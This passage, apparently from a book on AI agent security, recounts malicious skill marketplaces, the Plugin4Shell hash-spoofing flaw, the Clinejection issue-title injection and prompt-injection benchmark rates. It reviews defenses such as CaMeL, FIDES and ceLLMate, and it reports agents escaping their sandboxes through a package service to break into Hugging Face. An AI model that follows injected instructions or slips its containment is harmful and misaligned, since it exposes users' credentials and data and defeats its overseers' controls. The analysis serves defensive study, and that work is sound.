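Skill marketplaces are more like npm, the main registry of reusable JavaScript code, than Apple's App Store. Anyone could publish a package on npm without review. One program may depend on hundreds of packages, and a package could run a script as soon as it was installed, with the full permissions of the developer installing it.

In July 2018 an attacker used a reused password to log in to a maintainer's genuine npm account and publish a malicious version of eslint-scope, a popular programming tool. The malicious version stole other developers' npm credentials. Later that year a stranger offered to take over event-stream from a maintainer who no longer wanted the work, then added code to steal bitcoin from users of one wallet app. A stronger login would not have prevented the event-stream attack, because the maintainer had willingly given the stranger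 access.

The npm registry had offered two-factor login since 2017 but began requiring it only in February 2022, after more hijackings, starting with the maintainers of the 100 most widely used packages. In September 2025 a worm named Shai-Hulud used stolen credentials to infect over 500 packages, and GitHub, which owns npm, restricted the long-lived tokens that let software publish without a fresh login. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports that malware from the same family has since inserted hooks into Claude Code's settings, so that the malware runs whenever a session starts.

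### ClawHub's first malware

Attackers published hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub, the public marketplace for OpenClaw skills, within about three months of OpenClaw's release. OpenSourceMalware, which tracks malicious packages, counted 28 published between January 27 and 29, 2026, and another 386 between January 31 and February 2. The attackers disguised the skills as cryptocurrency trading tools and persuaded users to run commands that installed malware, which stole wallet keys, passwords and server credentials.

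The security company Koi found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 on ClawHub on February 1 and linked 335 of them to a single campaign, according to VPN Central's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills*. *From Automation to Infection* (2026), from Google's malware-scanning service VirusTotal, also reported hundreds. The two counts come from the same few days and probably overlap heavily.

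OpenClaw reacted much faster than npm or Google had, announcing that VirusTotal would scan every skill published on ClawHub. An AI model examines the whole package, including its instructions, rather than only comparing it with known malware. According to IT Digest, ClawHub automatically approves skills that look harmless, shows a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It also rescans every active skill daily. OpenClaw cautioned that the scanning was "not a silver bullet."

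*Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported more malicious skills in June, including two that stole data from Macs. It is hard to say how common such skills are across all marketplaces. *Technical Report* (2026), a study of the ClawHub and skills.sh marketplaces, confirmed 76 malicious payloads and found at least eight malicious skills still on ClawHub at publication. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) reported a much larger count.

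| Who counted | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, February 2026 | 2,857 | 341 | 12% |
| *Technical Report*, May 2026 | 3,984 | 76 payloads | About 2% |
| ESET, first half of 2026 | About 900,000 | More than 3,000 | About 0.3% |

The falling percentages don't show that the marketplaces became safer, because Koi examined one marketplace during an outbreak, ESET examined a far larger collection, and each defined "malicious" differently. The percentages also don't account for popularity, and one popular malicious skill can reach more agents than many that are rarely installed.

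Broader definitions produce higher figures. The *Technical Report* found a critical security problem in 13.4 percent of skills, but such a problem may be only a careless mistake. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributed 81.1 percent of the mismatches it classified in one registry to developer oversight, such as documentation errors, and 18.9 percent to hostile intent. But it also found multi-stage attack chains in 2,490 skills, or 5 percent of the registry.

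Scanners have the same trouble telling mistakes from attacks. *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes how a company ran Nvidia's scanner on 107 skills, plugins and sets of settings. None of the 276 serious alarms it raised were about anything malicious, and 269 were wrong. Some came from skills that quoted a typical attack and told the agent to ignore it. The scanner also blocked nine of the ten malicious skills the company had planted. But a person who has just dismissed 276 harmless alarms may well dismiss a warning about a real attack too.

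Some attackers also hide malicious instructions from reviewers. This is a particular problem in skills because the agent may read text that a person looking at the formatted page never sees. VirusTotal analyzed 35,878 skills in the third part of its *From Automation to Infection* series, published in October, and then covered hidden instructions in *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026).

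### A landing page and a link

The security company AIR tested whether an attacker would need to put anything malicious in the skill. In June 2026 it reported on a skill called brand-landingpage, supposedly for building web pages with Stitch, Google's design tool. AIR got the skill into a GitHub collection that already had about 36,000 stars, the site's equivalent of likes, and then advertised it on Instagram to marketers and designers (The Hacker News, 2026).

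The skill examined in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) contained no malicious code. It told the agent to consult the Stitch documentation, treat it as authoritative, install whatever was missing and avoid bothering the user with the details. These are sensible instructions for new software that changes often. The only problem was that the documentation's address belonged to AIR rather than Google.

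At first the web address led to the real documentation, and every scanner that AIR tried marked the skill as safe. Once people had installed it, AIR changed the page to tell agents to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address. By AIR's count, the skill reached about 26,000 agents.

No one has confirmed that number, and AIR was about to launch its own marketplace of vetted skills. There is better evidence for the method than for the scale. Three weeks earlier, the security company Trail of Bits had got malicious skills past ClawHub's detector, a scanner from Cisco and the three scanners that skills.sh uses. An attacker can test a skill against a public scanner and keep changing it until it passes. A scanner that checks only the package will also miss later changes to a page outside it.

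### 1.7 million installs

Criminals used a similar delay on skills.sh in July. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes how someone using the name Karli copied the code, including the skills, of Paperclip, a popular AI tool. The real project belongs to "paperclipai" on GitHub, and Karli put the copy under the name "getpaperclipai".

The copied skills appeared on skills.sh on July 5 with their original, harmless instructions. On July 11 Karli added a setup guide in seven places. The main skill files still described legitimate tasks but directed the agent to the guide if Paperclip needed installing. The guide contained instructions to download a program from Karli's server, run it and delete it. The program searched more than 100 locations for passwords, keys and other credentials, then sent back what it found.

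By August 2 the skills' counters showed more than 1.7 million installs in total. That overstates the number of victims, because one person could install several of the skills, or the same skill repeatedly, and the agent might not open the setup guide after an install. Zenity doesn't know how many people lost credentials.

In the same month, Karli also put the same kind of credential stealer into two packages on PyPI, the main registry of Python code. Outside researchers spotted the first in under two hours and the second within an hour. The skills stayed up for three weeks and were among the most popular on skills.sh during that time. PyPI had years of experience with malicious uploads, and researchers routinely watched it for new ones. The comparison isn't perfect, because skills and Python packages hide malware differently. GitHub and Vercel, which runs skills.sh, removed the skills within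 12 hours of Zenity's report.

Copies may remain on users' machines, though. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that people who installed the skills still have to remove them by hand. Google could delete DroidDream from phones because it controlled both the store and the software on the device.

A signature tied to a verified publisher would have made Karli's copy easier to tell from the original, if someone compared the names. Platforms could do more of this comparison themselves. Anthropic's plugin tools reject names that look like Anthropic's own, but Claude Code still installs a plugin with such a name. Cursor, another coding tool, requires every plugin in its marketplace to be open source and reviews updates, but it also tells users that they install plugins at their own risk.

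### Plugin4Shell

Plugins are packages that can bundle skills, connectors and code. Some marketplaces try to prevent later changes by pinning each plugin to one reviewed version. Most use Git, which identifies every saved version of a project by a hash. If the marketplace lists a version's 40-character hash, the agent should install that version even if the plugin's owner later changes the plugin.

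In September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* showed that four coding agents did not properly check that the plugin code they installed was the pinned version. An attacker who controlled a plugin's repository could create a branch, a separate line of work in Git, and name it after the pinned hash. The attacker could then make it the default branch and fill it with different code. When an agent requested the pinned version, Git returned the branch. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot then installed its contents without comparing them with the hash. Google's Gemini CLI had a variant of the flaw that used a different branch name.

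Windows would have caught this in an ordinary signed installer, because it calculates the hash of the file it received. The agents used the hash only to request a version. The fix is to check the version again after Git fetches it.

AIR called the flaw "zero-click", and Trent explains that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could replace a harmless plugin that a user had already installed. But the attacker first had to control the plugin's repository, perhaps through a stolen account. GitHub also rejects branch names that look like hashes, as AIR acknowledges, so the attack on three of the four agents needed a plugin hosted elsewhere. AIR's figure of millions of affected agents is the number of people who used these products, and far fewer would have had a suitable plugin.

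Taking over a repository may not be so hard. AIR says that attackers could take over, or had taken over, the repositories behind 925 skills in use, which reached 134,000 agents. These, like the 26,000, are AIR's own counts.

AIR told the four companies about the flaw in June, and they responded differently, according to Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026). Anthropic fixed Claude Code that month but didn't mention the fix in the release notes, so users had no special reason to update. AIR confirmed OpenAI's fix in August. Google decided not to repair Gemini CLI, which it was retiring for most users, and by early October nobody had reported a fix for Copilot. GitHub's documentation had described pinned plugins as safe from this kind of change.

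### What the signature would leave out

The hash check keeps a pinned plugin from changing unnoticed, which meets half of the second test of a hardened platform. The other half is a verified publisher. Agent platforms could verify publishers with methods Microsoft was already using in 1996, but they would inherit the weaknesses of those methods.

Attackers have already used one of those weaknesses in skills. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes fake copies of popular skills that came with a genuine updater from the text editor Notepad++. The updater had a valid signature, but like many Windows programs, it loaded a library from its own folder when it started, and the attacker had put a malicious library there. One of these skills was still on skills.sh in late November and had passed three security audits. A signature covering the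 whole package would at least have tied the malicious library to whoever assembled the package.

Code signing would not have covered the page that AIR changed, because the hash of the brand-landingpage skill included the page's web address but not its text. AIR could have signed the skill under a verified name, and a user could have pinned it to the reviewed version. Every check would still have passed after AIR rewrote the page, because the skill itself had not changed.

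This can happen even when the skill's author is honest. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that 349 skills mentioned example web addresses that now lead to scams. The people who wrote the skills probably assumed that nobody would ever use the addresses. Connectors have the same problem, because whoever runs the server behind one can change what it returns without touching the plugin. The business software company Red Hat (2026) points out that such a change goes through no review.

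An author can partly remedy this by putting all the instructions inside the package, where the signature covers them. The package can also list the hash of each page the skill relies on, so that the agent rejects a page that has changed, but then even a corrected typo in the documentation breaks the skill. Neither approach works for a skill that checks today's weather or a building newsletter, because it has to read new content.

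Apple faced the equivalent problem with ordinary code. In 2011 the security researcher Charlie Miller got a stock-price app through Apple's review, then had it download and run new code from his own server. Apple's rules already prohibited this, and the iPhone normally refuses to run code without a valid signature, but Miller had found a flaw in that check. Apple removed the app, expelled Miller from its developer program and fixed the flaw within days.

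The iPhone can enforce such a rule because the processor has to treat data as code before running it, and the operating system can require a signature at that point. An agent has no such point because it reads the signed skill, the user's request and the web page as parts of the same long text, and the model can act on a sentence without first turning it into a program.

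## Why prompt injection has no ready cure from the PC era

A PC also keeps instructions and data in the same memory, and attackers exploited this for years. If a program sets aside room for a 50-character name but doesn't check the length, an attacker can send a longer "name" that overwrites the neighboring memory and makes the processor run machine code hidden in the name. Blaster and Sasser both got into Windows through errors of this kind.

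Processor makers responded with the no-execute bit, which marks a region of memory as data. Microsoft added support for it in SP2. If a program tries to run anything stored in that region, the processor blocks it and Windows closes the program. This happens whatever the data contains, so an attacker can't get the data to run by changing its contents.

The rule against running data as code didn't end break-ins. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a 2026 paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, notes that attackers learned to string together pieces of the program's own code. They had to do this because the rule held. Databases have a comparable protection, in which a program sends its command first and the customer's details separately. If someone enters a command as their name, the database stores it as a name instead of running it.

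Eric Lawrence, who works on browser security at Microsoft, makes the comparison with the no-execute bit in *AI Injection Attacks*, on the blog text/plain, but doubts he knows enough about language models to say whether they could have anything like it. Today's models have no equivalent. Developers can label part of the text as data, but the label works only if the model follows it, and training only makes that likely.

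### What Microsoft already had in 1995

This is a serious problem for anyone who uses PC history to forecast the security of agents. The 2025 Second Thoughts essay *We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security* compares agents to Windows 95 but points out where the comparison fails. In 1995, secure operating systems were "already a mature science", and Microsoft's task was to move its customers onto one. The essay concludes of making AI secure, "We don't know how to do that", even in principle. A footnote credits some promising designs but says they all either restrict what agents can do or only make attacks harder.

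When the essay was written, its author knew of no real attacks of this kind, except for a few research papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise them. Criminals have since planted instructions in skills, as Karli did in July 2026. The author did expect more attacks, and sooner than on PCs, where viruses took 10 to 15 years to become a serious problem.

The main argument has held up better, although PCs were less secure than it implies. Windows NT's access checks never stopped a Trojan horse from using its victim's permissions, and nobody found a general cure for that. Prompt injection is a similar problem. The PC industry limited the damage from Trojan horses with sandboxes, signatures and safer defaults, so the lack of a cure for prompt injection doesn't by itself mean that these measures will fail for agents.

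### One comment on GitLab

Christodorescu and colleagues identify four reasons why those measures are harder to apply to agents. Their example is a browser agent whose user types "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". GitLab is a site where programmers store code and discuss problems with it, called issues. The agent needs permission to open issue 745 and write in its comment box, but it needs no other access to GitLab and none to the user's other accounts.

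**Policies change with each task.** An Android developer can list an app's permissions in advance because the app does a fixed set of jobs. An agent's rules for using GitLab depend on the user's request, so nobody can write them in advance, and they are out of date as soon as the user adds "summarize issue 745 for me". The platform could clear the agent's memory and work out new rules, which is safe but loses whatever the agent had learned. If the platform keeps the memory, it has to choose new permissions while that memory contains a stranger's text from issue 745.

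**Browser agents have no clear boundary at which to enforce rules.** Android can control access to the camera because every app has to ask for it in the same way. A browser agent looks at a page and clicks on it. The same spot on the screen may hold a button that posts a comment on one page and a button that deletes a project on the next, so a rule about clicks is nearly useless. In *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) tried to stop an agent from going directly to Hacker News, but the agent looked it up on a search engine and clicked the result.

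**The trusted computing base is probabilistic.** Some part of the system has to decide whether an action breaks the rules. In Windows that part is AccessCheck, which always returns the same result for the same inputs. A model might be right 99 times in 100, and an attacker can keep trying until it makes a mistake, or use software to search for wording that causes one. Adding a second model to check the first makes this harder, but attackers can tune their text to fool both.

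**Agents sometimes have to follow instructions they find.** An agent may need to follow up a related issue, as with the bug report mentioned earlier. It also learns to use a new tool by reading the documentation, which is largely instructions. Web browsers face a similar problem with scripts, which arrive while the page is loading, but a site's owner can list the allowed sources and the hash of each approved script. An agent's user can't draw up such a list because they rarely know in advance what the agent will need to read.

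A better model might help with the last of these because it would infer the user's intent more accurately. It would also reduce the error rate, where AI companies have made the most measurable progress.

### One in a thousand

Gray Swan, a security company, runs public contests to attack AI models and turns the best attacks into tests. On one of these tests, a single strong attack against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 percent of the time, rising to 63 percent with 100 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Anthropic reports a success rate of about 0.1 percent for one attempt against its later model Claude Opus 4.7, and 5 to 6 percent after 100 attempts by an attacker who adapts to the model's responses.

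Figures from September 2026 come from a newer Gray Swan test, whose attacks try to make agents steal data, destroy it, take over systems or send money:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 27.0% |

The Claude figures are from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, and the GPT figures are from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The two companies used almost the same set of about 1,800 attacks but slightly different safeguards. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 percent of attempts in the company's own tests of instructions hidden in outside material, up from 96.23 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

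Now suppose a criminal sends a million emails, each with an attack as good as those in the test, and an agent reads every one. At a success rate of 0.1 percent:

1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 agents that do what the criminal wants

If 0.1 percent of a million malicious emails succeeded, the attacker would get into a thousand mailboxes, compared with 47,000 at Opus 4.5's rate of 4.7 percent. That is a valuable improvement, but the emails cost almost nothing to send, so the attack would still be worthwhile. For one user, the risk builds up over time. If an agent reads one such email a day, and each has an independent 0.1 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works within a year is 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 31 percent. Few people receive a well-made attack every day now, though that could change if attacks on agents become profitable.

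The 0.1 percent in that calculation is a rough estimate. Fable 5.1's rate comes from only five successes in 7,124 runs, so the true rate for those attacks could easily be 50 percent lower or higher. It is also an average over many different attacks. A million copies of one email would probably not produce a thousand successes, because most emails would fail on almost every agent and a few might work on a large share of them. An attacker can look for one of those few by testing emails on a copy of the same product before sending any.

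Changing the test can also change the result. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, the attack success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts was 2.0 percent in an earlier version of the Gray Swan test and 4.8 percent in a later version with more scenarios and 670 more attacks. The headline refers to a different result, in which Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's product safeguards on. The article also notes that OpenAI had admitted the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

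The most worrying figures are for a more determined attacker. Gray Swan trained an automated one on 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against newer ones:

| Model | Scenarios broken | Scenarios broken with added detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

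The detectors inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. Anthropic calls the setup deliberately permissive, since real attackers don't usually know the exact task and repeated attempts raise their risk of being caught. That is fair, but Fable 5.1 had looked almost immune to coding attacks in the other test, where 15 attempts succeeded 0.3 percent of the time. It also did much worse than Sonnet 5, a less capable model, so more capable models aren't always more resistant.

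An agent's vulnerability to prompt injection also depends on the kind of work it does. Fable 5.1's failures in the first test were mostly in tasks where it operated a computer through the screen. VentureBeat reported an even wider gap for the older Claude Opus 4.6. It resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but on a graphical interface, 200 attempts broke through 57.1 percent of the time, even with safeguards.

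*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defenses that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. Its main evidence is that researchers spent years trying to make image-recognition models resist doctored pictures, and attackers kept defeating those defenses. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and attack success rates have fallen faster than that history would suggest. But determined attackers still succeed, as the conjecture predicts, and a company that relies on the model alone to protect its users is assuming the conjecture is wrong.

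### "Can you run this for me?"

Even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would have failed Anthropic's February 2026 test, described earlier, in which Claude Code sent out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. The employee had received an ordinary-looking email from a colleague, which asked them to run something and included text ready to paste into Claude Code.

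Once the employee pasted the text, it counted as the user's own instruction, which the model should follow. Anthropic points out that a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same.

After the exercise, staff shared the working text on the company's internal Slack. Somebody then noticed that several internal agents read Slack, so they added a unique marker to the discussion to detect whether an agent picked up the text.

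Phishing has worked on people for decades in much the same way as prompt injection works on agents. PC security never cured it and could only make a successful trick less useful to the attacker, for instance by blocking a program's access to important files even if the victim ran it.

### Planning before reading

Several research groups now limit what a model can do after a successful prompt injection, instead of trying to make it immune. In one approach, the agent decides on its steps before it reads anything a stranger could have written.

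CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this with two models, an arrangement that Willison had proposed in 2023. In the office-move example from earlier, it would work roughly like this:

1. A privileged model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that searches the mail for "office move", has the results summarized and saves the summary.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
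3. A quarantined model reads the emails and writes the summary. It has no tools.

An attacker can put an instruction to forward an invoice in the newsletter's footer, but the program has no step that sends mail, and the quarantined model that reads the footer can't add one.

This isn't enough when the plan uses something from the data. If the user asks the agent to send a report to the address in Bob's notes, an attacker who can edit the notes can change the address without changing the plan. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. The interpreter checks these labels against a policy before each tool call, and can refuse to send a confidential report to an address that isn't on the report's list of readers.

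*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a test with simulated mail, banking, travel and messaging accounts, and performs tasks about as well as an ordinary agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss of usefulness "comparatively modest" and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

CaMeL's guarantee covers the agent's actions and the movement of data, but not whether what the quarantined model writes is true, so a footer could still make that model leave the moving date out of the summary. CaMeL also needs tools with clear meanings, such as "send email". Other researchers have extended it to agents that click on screens, but Meng and colleagues note that attackers can change what the screen shows so that the agent takes a wrong step that its plan allows.

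### What FIDES costs

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft with more detailed measurements. FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. One marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and anything the agent derives from a mixture of the two counts as untrusted. The other lists who may read the data. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may receive a text that draws on both.

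FIDES then lets the agent take a consequential step, such as a payment, only if untrusted data did not influence the decision. It also lets the agent send data only to people listed as allowed to read it.

FIDES keeps untrusted text out of the planning model's decisions by storing it in a variable that the planner can pass to a tool without reading. When the planner needs to know something about the text, FIDES can have a quarantined model read it and give a restricted answer. Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. If the quarantined model can answer only yes or no, an attacker who controls the email can influence the plan by only a single bit. The quarantined model puts the date and time in another variable, which goes to the calendar without the planner reading it. The attacker might still get a fake meeting added,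 but the email can't make the agent transfer money instead.

With GPT-4o as the model, an unprotected agent fell for 152 attacks in AgentDojo. FIDES fell for none with its rules on. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three, which the researchers examined and judged harmless or wrongly scored. The protection came at a high price in ordinary tasks, with no attack under way:

| Kind of task | Completed without protection | Completed with FIDES |
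|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 47.6% |

The simple average falls from 84 to 50 percent. Costa and colleagues emphasize that FIDES completed 8 percent more tasks than a basic agent bound by the same rules, but a company deciding whether to add FIDES would compare it with an unprotected agent.

GPT-4o caused part of the loss because it sometimes mixed up the sealed variables or opened one unnecessarily. With the reasoning model o1, the completion rate for travel rose from 41 to 68 percent. Both models are now old, and a current one would probably lose less.

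A better model can't recover all of it, though. In many of the banking tasks, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and FIDES blocked the payment because those instructions came from untrusted data. That was correct under its rules, but it stopped what the user had asked for. Somebody has to decide which files to trust, and nobody has done that for most people's mail and documents.

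Labels can also become too broad to be useful. After an agent combines text from many sources, the system must assume, to be safe, that the result depends on all of them. Eventually almost everything is labeled untrusted and almost nobody is allowed to receive it. FIDES also tracks only direct movement of data, so someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still be able to infer a little about what it read.

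### Checking the request behind the click

ceLLMate deals with the blurred boundary in browsers. Meng and colleagues noticed that whatever an agent clicks, the browser has to send a request to the website before anything changes there. A click is just a position on the screen, but the request that adds a new login key to a GitLab account is always recognizable as such. Their browser extension checks every request and blocks those that the task doesn't need.

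To do this, it needs an "agent sitemap", in which the website's developers list its important requests and what each one does. They also write a set of possible rules, such as "allow a purchase up to this amount". When the user types a task, a model chooses the rules that fit, and the user confirms them. The model's only input is the task and the available rules, so a malicious page can't influence its choice. The extension can also count requests, since an agent with a $50 limit could otherwise place two orders of $49.

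In tests, three leading models chose the right rules for more than 94 percent of tasks. They did less well when a shopping task also required a number, such as a maximum price, getting everything right in 81 to 97 percent of cases. The user's confirmation could catch some mistakes. It is still a permission prompt, but it appears once and describes the whole task, so it is more like the plans that Claude Code users often rejected than the commands they nearly always approved.

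Meng and colleagues tested ceLLMate's blocking on GitLab with tasks similar to the one about issue 745. They assumed that prompt injection had already succeeded and used 12 scripts to act as a completely hijacked agent. The scripts tried to steal access tokens, delete projects and add the attacker as a collaborator. ceLLMate blocked all 12. It slowed a series of page loads by 7.25 to 15 percent, depending on the size of the sitemap, which users would hardly notice next to the model's own processing time. The researchers did not measure how many ordinary tasks would fail because of a missing rule.

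All 12 attacks required something the rules forbade, so the result shows that ceLLMate enforces its rules, but not how often attackers would need to break them. An agent allowed to comment can still post a company secret in a comment. ceLLMate also can't read WebSockets, the live connections many sites use for instant updates, and it adds no protection on sites without a sitemap.

That last gap could be the biggest. The researchers made their GitLab sitemap by hand, and every other site would need one too. They doubt that most websites will soon offer MCP connectors for agents, noting that most sites took about two decades to adopt encrypted connections. Sitemaps take less work, but site owners would be doing it mainly to protect people from somebody else's agent.

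### Is a cure necessary?

Browsers are a good argument that agents can be secured without teaching the model to recognize malicious instructions. They routinely run scripts from strangers, so their designers assume that any script may be hostile and restrict what it can reach. The browser doesn't have to recognize the malicious ones. If the same approach worked for agents, it wouldn't matter much whether the model obeyed an injected instruction.

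Sandboxing works for some tasks. An offline coding agent with only a copy of one project and no passwords can do little damage beyond spoiling the project, and its user can review the changes afterwards. Willison has identified three things that make agents worth attacking: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of them makes data theft much harder.

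But people want all three. Lawrence's example is a user who asks an agent to book a table, order flowers and email a calendar reminder to their wife. The agent needs a payment card, the user's mail and calendar, and access to unfamiliar websites. A browser can keep a flower shop's script away from the user's mail because it tracks which site every script came from and the flower shop never needs the mail. The agent, however, has to carry information from one to the other.

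Another objection is that a capable enough agent will break out of any container. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI's agents ran in separate sandboxes, with some of the model's safeguards off and no outsider directing them. They all had access to an internal service for downloading software packages, which they turned into a way to communicate with one another and reach the internet. They gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters and broke into Hugging Face.

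*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes this to a badly built container, since the sandboxes blocked direct connections but not those through the package service. That seems right, and the approved address in Cowork was the same mistake. But browser designers only have to worry about scripts that attackers write. An agent that looks for a way around every obstacle will test its container even when nobody is attacking it, so small gaps are more likely to matter.

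Containment is still the more promising defense, because developers can inspect its rules and fix its failures one at a time, as Anthropic did with Cowork's proxy. It also benefits from every improvement in the model, since fewer attacks then reach the barrier. But it can't stop an agent from misusing a permission that the task requires, and none of the four tests for a hardened platform covers that case. A mail agent could run in a strict sandbox, with verified extensions, safe defaults and the latest updates, and still forward an invoice to a stranger because of instructions in an email.

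## Which attacks on agents could force a change

One forwarded invoice would not make a company redesign its agent. Microsoft lived with viruses for years before it changed the defaults in Windows. The worms that finally moved it, from Code Red to Blaster, had most of these features in common:

- They spread by themselves, so the damage outran anyone trying to contain it.
- Their victims noticed, because computers restarted and networks stalled.
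- The platform was plainly at fault. Many of the victims had done nothing except leave a computer connected.
- Large customers suffered, and some reconsidered using Microsoft's products.
- A fix was available. By the time of Blaster, Microsoft had already written the firewall.

Melissa was as famous as any of these attacks but changed little. It overloaded mail servers at large organizations, yet Microsoft took another 23 years to block macros from the internet by default. Somebody had to open each copy, the macro did only what Microsoft had designed macros to do, and companies relied on macros for ordinary work. Publicity and important victims were not enough to force a change without clear fault and a fix that customers would accept.

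The list of features was drawn from a few worms, so a newer case is a better test of it. The blogger Stéphane Robert points out that npm automatically ran the install scripts in strangers' packages for sixteen years. The thefts of 2018 eventually led npm to tighten its login rules, but it kept running the scripts by default. The Shai-Hulud worm of September 2025 had more of the features on the list, since it copied itself from package to package and npm ran it automatically. A rival tool, pnpm, had already turned such scripts off in January 2025, which showed that developers could work that way. Later worms of the same family reached large companies, apparently including GitHub, which owns npm. According to Hive Security, GitHub confirmed in May 2026 that a poisoned extension had compromised an employee's computer, and the thieves offered about 3,800 internal repositories for $50,000.

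On July 8, 2026, npm turned install scripts off by default (Gooding, 2026, *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*). That was about ten months after the first npm worm. Microsoft took just under twelve months after Blaster to turn the Windows firewall on by default. The breach at GitHub may have sped up the work on npm but did not start it, because GitHub had already published a plan for a safer npm in September 2025.

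### An issue title reaches Cline's users

Cline is an open-source coding agent whose makers had celebrated five million installs. In December 2025 they set up another agent, running on Claude, to sort the issues that people filed on the project's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could set it off. The security researcher Adnan Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, worked out how an attacker could get from there to Cline's users:

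1. The issue's title went straight into the prompt. A title that looked like an error message could tell Claude to install a helper program.
2. The helper ran the attacker's code on the machine that did the sorting.
3. That code filled a store of files, which Cline's automated jobs shared, with junk until GitHub discarded the genuine files. It then put altered ones in their place.
4. Overnight, the job that built Cline's test release loaded the altered files, which let the attacker steal the tokens for publishing it. The same tokens could publish the regular release.

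Claude Opus 4.5 followed the planted instruction in all of Khan's tests, even though a single strong attack had rarely worked on it in Gray Swan's tests.

Khan reported the flaw privately on January 1, 2026, and followed up three times without a useful reply. An attacker also found it and, on January 28, filed an issue with an instruction hidden in its title, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Khan went public on February 9, and Cline removed the sorting agent the same day. Cline also tried to replace its publishing tokens but deleted the wrong one. On February 17 someone used the token that still worked to release a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw. grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* reports about 4,000 downloads in eight hours.

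*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) considers whether the attacker learned the method from Khan's publication. That is unlikely, because the malicious issue is 12 days older than the publication. But the publication may have prompted the attacker to use the token while it still worked.

The attacker left Cline's own program unchanged and added a legitimate agent, though a credential stealer would have been just as easy to add. The attack also didn't spread by itself. Publicity seems to have been the main reason Cline acted, since 39 days of private warnings achieved nothing and Cline removed the sorting agent within a day of one blog post. Cline then switched to a way of publishing that doesn't rely on stored tokens, according to Particle.news' *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw*. In June, GitHub stopped less trusted jobs from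 changing the shared store, which blocked one step of the attack for everyone.

### Quiet thefts

Some people who installed OpenClaw on purpose had exposed it to strangers. Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' defenses for a living, found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages on the open internet with a quick search. Krebs on Security reports that a visitor could read the agent's passwords and months of private messages, and alter what the agent showed its owner.

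These agents were about as exposed as a PC without a firewall in 2003. PC owners could notice the Blaster worm because it crashed their machines, but an agent's owner would see no sign that someone had copied its passwords. O'Reilly counted open pages rather than thefts, so the number of victims could be anywhere from none to hundreds.

An attack through an AI agent can badly hurt a company and still put little pressure on the agent's vendor. The Hacker News' *Attacker Hijacks AI Coding Assistant Session, Spreads Shai-Hulud Across About 100 Repositories* (2026) describes a case from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. An attacker took over an active coding assistant session at a software company. The assistant recommended a package that the attacker had poisoned, and somebody accepted it. The attacker later released the Shai-Hulud malware inside the company, where it stole secrets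 and product source code. Mandiant's public account names neither the company nor the assistant, so the assistant's other customers have no reason to complain to its vendor.

### A worm that starts when the agent does

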